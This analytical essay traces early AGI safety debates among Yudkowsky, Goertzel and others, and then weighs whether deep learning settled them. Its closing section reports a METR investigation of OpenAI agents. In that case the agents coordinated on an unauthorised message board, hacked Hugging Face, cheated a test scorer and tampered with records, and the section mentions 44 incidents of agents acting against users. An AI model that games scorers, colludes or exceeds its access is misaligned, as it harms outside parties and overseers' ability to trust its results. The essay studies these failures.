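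The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the system checks every change with the same method, which has a 5 percent chance of being unsound but never lets a bad change through if it is sound. The total risk then never exceeds 5 percent, however many changes the system makes. Yudkowsky wanted this kind of solution, and he thought exact methods might work because self-modification begins inside a computer chip, which behaves very predictably. Using the same tests for every change would also make some failures occur together, but even good tests may miss a rare error each time, so the total risk would keep growing.

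The chance of failure may also change over time. If it starts at 1 percent and halves with every modification, the total risk never reaches 2 percent. If it falls more slowly, to a half of 1 percent, then a third, then a quarter, the total risk reaches about 19 percent after a billion modifications and keeps rising. A system that improves at checking its own work might follow the first pattern. But its changes may become harder to check as they become more ambitious, which would raise the chance of failure.

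Not every change puts the goals at risk. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky worried about changes to the parts of a system that choose actions or control further self-modification, but was relaxed about how it finds a mathematical proof, as long as something reliable checks the result. If only 1,000 of the billion changes affect those parts, a failure rate of one in a billion per change gives a total risk of one in a million.

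Finally, the formula treats the first failure as permanent. If the system or its operators detect and reverse 99 percent of failures, a failure rate of one in a billion effectively becomes one in 100 billion, and the total risk falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. If the original rate is one in a million, a permanent failure is still almost certain. The case for heuristic safeguards therefore depends on how often errors occur and how reliably someone can reverse them, and nobody in the debate had measured either.

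Yudkowsky expected errors in goals to go uncorrected because no observation would contradict them, even if a tenth of a system's values changed. By contrast, a system that believes objects fall upward will soon make wrong predictions, which its healthy parts can notice. One possible remedy is to keep a protected copy of the original goals and compare it with the current ones, which Omohundro's argument suggests a goal-directed agent would have reason to do. But this is difficult in a system like OpenCog, where behaviour depends on many interacting processes and not only on a list of goals.

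Readers of the post also proposed layers of safeguards. Two safeguards that each miss 10 percent of failures will both miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, but 10 percent if the same trick defeats both. One reader was virtually certain that a superhuman machine would find such a trick. Yudkowsky accepted automatic alarms as a fallback because they might reveal an unsafe approach early enough for its builders to abandon it, but he thought it suicidal to correct the problem and carry on. He also pointed out that an alarm will survive self-modification only if the system's goals make it prefer being stopped and examined, and nobody knew how to arrange that.

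### The trade-off as funders heard it

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated by phone and email whether the Singularity Institute's work deserved donations. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether it did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the institute but was speaking for himself. He said that a program that maximizes some quantity is easier to write than one that stops when it has enough, although the second kind is safer. He also thought that letting early versions of a system help write later ones was the easier route to superintelligence. But if a system can rewrite its own code, harmful side effects become very hard to rule out.

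Karnofsky expected the natural kind of AGI to build to be a safer one that worked like Google Maps. It would predict the results of possible actions and report the best one, but leave people to act. Tallinn answered that a short extra program could carry out the system's recommendations automatically, and that competing groups would be under pressure to add one. Karnofsky doubted that people would do this if it was unsafe. He thought the most likely outcome was that people working with narrow AI tools would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

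By 2013 the institute had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its own leaders described a similar trade-off. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a meeting between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and two critics, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He contrasted this with a system designed for safety from the beginning, and gave aircraft autopilots as an imperfect analogy.

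MIRI conceded much of what Fox and Sotala had argued about who would build the first AGI, but drew a different conclusion. Yudkowsky did not expect to be able to rescue a careless project by handing it research results at the last moment. He thought a project would need to take safety seriously from the start. Builders could reuse individual parts of a heuristic system in a Friendly AI, he thought, but probably could not add Friendliness to a finished one. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research was done, the later in development builders could add protections. MIRI's strategy left it with little to offer if the fastest projects ignored MIRI.

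They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions that produced it. He reused the example of smiling faces from his dispute with Hibbard. An AI whose programmers have misunderstood its goal might pass 10,000 trials because making people happy is its only way to make them smile, then switch to producing smiling faces directly once it can.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI strangely brittle. Steinhardt argued that conditions change all the time, so a system without protection against such changes would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei suggested that working well and being safe might go together to some extent. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but saw no reason why the reverse should be true. Steinhardt's argument is convincing about an AI's beliefs, because mistaken beliefs interfere with almost any task.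 It is less convincing about goals, since the AI in the example understands the world well and gets exactly what it seeks.

### What would have changed their minds

Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. A careful philosophical paper would be enough. He also expected experiments with early systems to change his views, and said they might lead to a pause in development. Wang thought that consensus could come only from further research, and that he could learn little about adaptive systems from arguments about systems like AIXI. Karnofsky would have changed his mind about the Singularity Institute's work if someone had persuaded him on the details, or if enough people qualified to judge it had agreed with it.

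Yudkowsky wanted proposals to solve one small part of the problem and let people know that the solution had worked. He said Friendly AI might be easier than he expected if an AI's internal concepts turned out to be easy to understand. He would also have been more hopeful if he had expected a series of gradually worsening AI accidents that gave people time to learn, but he did not.

The experiments Goertzel proposed could have reassured him but not Yudkowsky. Suppose both start out thinking a design has a 50 percent chance of staying safe as it becomes more capable, and an early version then behaves well. Goertzel might assume that safe designs behave well at that stage 95 percent of the time and unsafe ones 50 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, his estimate would rise to about 66 percent. Yudkowsky expected the important failures to appear only after a system became far more capable.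 If he assumed that unsafe designs also behave well 95 percent of the time while they are weak, his estimate would stay at 50 percent, however many early versions behaved well.

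## Did deep learning settle the dispute?

The most general AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks, which came from neither OpenCog nor the Singularity Institute. Such a network starts with random connection strengths, and a training program adjusts them, example by example, to reduce the network's errors. Engineers call this deep learning when the network has many layers. A large language model is a network trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Both sides of the older dispute can claim credit for the success of these systems, though there is also a case that neither deserves it.

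### Where the people and programmes went

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, moved from theory to this kind of engineering. After Webmind he took a doctorate at IDSIA, where he worked with Marcus Hutter on AIXI and completed his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008, according to the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*. The next year he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, according to Edge's *Shane Legg*.

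David Silver, Joel Veness and Hutter, who had worked on MC-AIXI, also went to DeepMind, as did Laurent Orseau, who had helped devise the delusion box. Silver led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, which combined tree search with neural networks and beat the world's leading Go players.

The older programmes continue on a far smaller scale. In the February 2026 update of his guide, Wang lists AIXI, NARS, Cyc and OpenCog among the AGI projects he considers very active. The guide contains little information about their recent progress, because many of the project descriptions he quotes are old. The Cyc entry still gives the early aim of encoding at least a million facts. The OpenCog entry describes experiments with virtual agents and a humanoid robot, but omits Hyperon, the rewrite of OpenCog with its own programming language, MeTTa. In March 2025, users of the open-source version of NARS were still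 discussing its foundations with Wang in the mailing-list thread that Michaud started. AIXI theory has the clearest record of new results, largely because Hutter and others now apply its mathematics to neural networks.

### Tuned by trial

Deep learning seems at first to favor the heuristic side, because engineers choose a network's size, structure and training settings mostly by trying them out, and they have no theorem for predicting what the finished network will do. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues compared five kinds of network. They gave one kind a tape as extra memory, which should have helped it predict, but it was among the worst on one of their main tests. They could only guess that it had failed to learn how to use the tape.

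But the heuristic side had argued for more than testing, and Marvin Minsky and Ben Goertzel expected intelligence to need many different mechanisms. A language model, by contrast, comes from one training method applied to one kind of structure. Wang's guide classes ChatGPT, AIXI and NARS as "unified" projects, and OpenCog and Soar as "integrated" ones.

Developers may be returning to systems assembled from several methods. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, write that leading developers now combine networks with symbolic methods in systems such as Fable and Astra, and that these are no longer purely statistical language models. If so, the earlier builders of assembled systems were right that one method would not be enough, though they did not expect the central part to be a network that learned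 from text.

### Trained to predict

The case for the probabilistic side begins with the training loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and its loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. A standard technique called arithmetic coding can use these predictions to compress the data into a file almost exactly as long as the total loss, so predicting data well and compressing it are the same task.

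Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review mostly of their own work at DeepMind, argue that this training also leads to Bayesian prediction. Suppose a network is trained on sequences of coin tosses, half from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and half from one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Among the sequences that begin with heads, 82 percent continue with heads, so the network minimises its loss by predicting an 82 percent chance of heads. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. After one toss of heads, the coin is 90 percent likely to be the one that favours heads, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Nobody has to program the theorem into the network, and the mix of training data takes the place of a prior.

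The match is exact only if the network is large enough to represent the ideal predictor and training finds it. This happens in simple cases. Networks trained on coin tosses matched the Bayesian predictions, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. Grau-Moya and colleagues then used data from suffix trees, the hypotheses in MC-AIXI, to test transformers, the type of network in most language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time. On sequences of 256 bits, the large versions of both predicted about as well as context-tree weighting, the exact Bayesian method for this data.

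### Networks and random programs

If the training data were the outputs of random programs, the same argument implies that an ideal network would learn Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with a programming language of seven instructions, a variant of the one in Legg and Veness's intelligence test. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. They trained each network on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

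Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly, so the researchers compared the networks' losses with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. To calculate this limit, they took the program behind each sequence, removed instructions that did nothing, and worked out its prior probability. If that probability is 2^−40, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 40 bits on the whole sequence. It may lose far fewer, because other programs can print the same output. On average, all the networks lost less than the limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the researchers describe the limit as rather loose, and Solomonoff's predictor would also lose less than it, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

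Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But when the researchers lengthened the sequences from 256 symbols to 1,024, transformers failed badly, even on the suffix-tree data where they had matched context-tree weighting, a Bayesian method that works at any length. The likely cause was the way transformers record each symbol's position, which is unrelated to Bayesian theory.

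Most random programs print something dull. A simple statistical model of which instructions follow which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, favouring some programs in this way keeps the predictor universal as long as no program's probability falls to zero. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) develops the idea of training networks on random computation before training them on real data. *Proof idea*, a forum post, sketches an argument that Bayesian learning over a network's connection strengths is a limited form of Solomonoff induction, but its author warns readers not to take it too seriously yet.

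Compression gives more evidence. Genewein and colleagues report that DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0 percent of its original size, compared with 61.7 percent for PNG. It compressed audio to 21.0 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the compressor. Chinchilla has 70 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the data came to only 1 gigabyte. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that large models do worse than standard compressors when their own size is included. Networks with up to 20 million adjustable numbers can beat standard compressors on this measure, but only on kinds of data they were trained on.

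Hutter's prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia avoids the problem by counting the size of the decompression program. The leading entry uses a group of neural networks to predict each bit, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026). The prize also inspired *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression of the visual puzzles in François Chollet's ARC-AGI.

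### The case against

Zenil and colleagues deny that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They argue that training makes a network match whatever data it receives, and that nothing in the loss makes it weight explanations by program length. They also think compression is a weak test, because a compressor can exploit repetition without finding the rule behind the data. In one of their experiments, context-tree weighting predicted the next bit much better than a transformer but was no better at recovering the mechanism that produced the data.

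They tested 26 versions of language models on streams of digits from a known class of small programs. If a Bayesian mixture gives 10 percent weight to a simple method that predicts by counting past digits, its total loss can exceed that method's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, even the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

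The median result is evidence against the claim that these models are good universal predictors. The result for the best three is weaker evidence, because a mixture that gave the counting method a weight of 1 in 128 could be up to 7 bits behind it, and Solomonoff's theory does not require a weight of 10 percent. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion adjustable numbers, and had been trained on text instead of digit streams. Zenil also has an interest in the result, since the paper favours a rival method he helped develop, which lists small programs and runs them.

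The theoretical disagreement is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest. Genewein and colleagues describe ordinary text as a highly biased but approximately universal mixture, not as Solomonoff's prior itself, and they expect a network to learn short programs only if the data reward it for doing so. They also report a test in which leading language models systematically broke a rule that Bayesian predictions must obey, and they attribute this failure to the gap between real networks and ideal ones.

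Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much this gap can matter. Suppose a network copies the ideal predictor except after one opening sequence, which has a probability of one in a million. After that opening, it guesses at random for 10,000 bits. The mistake adds at most 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.01 bits, to its average loss, so it would be hard to detect in ordinary testing. But in an environment that always produces the opening and then continues predictably, the network's total squared error rises by 5,000. If that environment also has a prior probability of one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error there is at most about 14.

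Li and Teng's general result is that a small average gap guarantees good performance on average but allows very bad performance in environments with a low prior probability. As a remedy, they suggest adding more examples of rare but important tasks to the training data. If translating between two programming languages takes c bits, switching from one to the other can multiply the effect of the gap by about 4^c, which is roughly a million when c is 10. Li and Teng drafted the proofs with AI tools and then checked them. The work is very recent, so other mathematicians have had little time to examine it.

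Prediction is only half of AIXI, which also has to choose actions. Networks can learn part of how to choose actions through prediction. In one DeepMind experiment, a transformer was trained on 10 million chess games to predict how highly a strong chess engine would rate each position or move. It then played well without searching ahead, though not as well as the engine. But Genewein and colleagues warn that predicting well is not enough to act well in an interactive environment.

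The probabilistic side can fairly claim to have the best available explanation of why training a network to predict might produce general ability. But engineers did not learn from that explanation which networks to build, and its guarantees apply to an ideal that real networks only partly match.

### Data and computing power

On a third reading, deep learning's success shows both sides were wrong, because neither based its plans on huge amounts of data and computing power. MC-AIXI had to learn every game from nothing. Goertzel wanted to teach Novamente through experience in a simulated world, at a pace a human teacher could follow. Doug Lenat came closest when he called content the bottleneck to AI, but he expected people to write it by hand.

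The experiments with random programs support part of this reading. Larger networks generally predicted better, whatever their structure. Grau-Moya and colleagues also explain that human text has an advantage over random programs because people wrote it, so it reflects the problems they want to solve. A random program is very unlikely to print anything a person would care about.

This advantage matters because both sides had struggled to give their systems background knowledge. Jan Leike and Hutter had shown that AIXI could behave absurdly with a bad prior, and nobody could specify a good one. Lenat's staff spent decades typing in common-sense knowledge and never finished. Training on human text gives a network a rough substitute for both a good prior and hand-entered common sense, but nobody can fully inspect the prior it produces.

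Data and computing power explain why the method worked when it did, but not why next-word prediction should lead to arithmetic or chess, which the compression theory is meant to explain. They also don't show when a network will fail, which engineers still find out by testing. The third reading is therefore right about what both sides missed when they planned their systems, but wrong if it means that their ideas had no further use.

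### What Wang and Goertzel concluded

Wang does not accept that deep learning settled the dispute. In his guide, he complains that many people now treat AGI and language models as the same thing. He argues that whether they are right depends on how AGI is defined. If it means solving every problem that people can solve, language models look like the natural route. He associates NARS with a different aim, a system that can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. He also regards claims that AGI has arrived as personal opinions, because a demonstration usually shows one instance of an ability rather than the general ability.

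In the 2025 mailing-list discussion, Wang classed deep learning as heuristic, writing that the mainstream "is after whatever 'works'" and pays little attention to the limits of probability theory. Another participant replied that networks learn their own intermediate categories and that most new things are combinations of familiar parts. He thought the real weakness was the separation of training from use. Wang answered with his example of newly invented words. Both could be right, since a network may handle new combinations well and still be unable to revise its basic categories after training ends.

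Goertzel's view was closer to a compromise. In a 2023 paper, *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he argued that gradually improving language models was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI, but that they could be important parts of a larger design. This view is unsurprising given his commitment to integrated systems, and he was judging the models of mid-2023, which were much weaker than those of 2026. The combination of networks with symbolic methods that Zenil and colleagues describe fits his claim about a larger design better than his claim about gradual improvement.

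### Early safety arguments and learned systems

The safety theorists of the 2000s mostly reasoned about agents with an explicit utility function, but nobody writes one for a language model. Its behaviour comes from training on text and then, usually, from reinforcement learning on tasks, so any goals it has are learned.

The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a computer-security test hacked Hugging Face, an outside company. Two METR staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying why. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents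 had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, including by tampering with records. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This looks much like the delusion box, since the agents worked on the measure of success instead of the task. But Mark Ring and Orseau had derived their result for an agent that maximises the reward it receives and has unlimited computing power. The OpenAI agents may have learned to value high scores for their own sake, taken a high score to be what their instructions asked for, or repeated a habit that training had rewarded. All three explanations fit what happened in July, but they lead to different predictions about tasks with no scorer, or tasks where an honest solution is just as easy. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent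 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour comes from particular reinforcement-learning training. Until they do, the incident resembles the prediction but does not confirm the reasoning behind it.

The same caution applies to Steve Omohundro's drives. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote about the incident in Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. This explanation relies on Omohundro's point that different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful, but not on his claim that self-improving systems become utility maximisers, and it doesn't require that the agents wanted to survive.

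In the dispute over smiles, Bill Hibbard held that a capable machine could tell a smiley face from a happy person, and language models now can. But agents that try to trick a scorer into accepting a cheat presumably know they are cheating. This fits Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer that a machine can know what people mean without pursuing it.

Learned systems also give new support to Yudkowsky's warning that a statistical guarantee holds only under the conditions that produced it. The transformers that matched a Bayesian predictor at 256 symbols but failed at 1,024 are a small example, and Li and Teng's theorem shows that good average results can hide much larger failures. Jacob Steinhardt had replied to Yudkowsky that a system this brittle would fail long before it became superintelligent. The transformers' failure did appear early and was easy to find, but a failure that needs a one-in-a-million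 opening might be harder to find.

Zenil and colleagues challenge the idea of a hard takeoff driven by a network that trains on its own output. They argue that a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor will at best be a copy, and that if the training is imperfect, there is no reason to expect the differences to be improvements. The result has to be checked against something outside the model, such as an experiment, a proof checker or measured performance. This rules out one simple route to rapid self-improvement but not the one Yudkowsky feared, because a system that writes software can run it and see whether it works better.

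Cotra called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. In 2014 Yudkowsky did not expect a series of gradually worsening accidents that people could learn from. The Decoder mentions a report of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so at least some warnings have come before any system permanently escaped human control. That counts against Yudkowsky's expectation and in favour of Goertzel's plan to learn from early systems. Goertzel, however, had imagined learning from experiments with artificial toddlers, not from a system breaking into an outside company.
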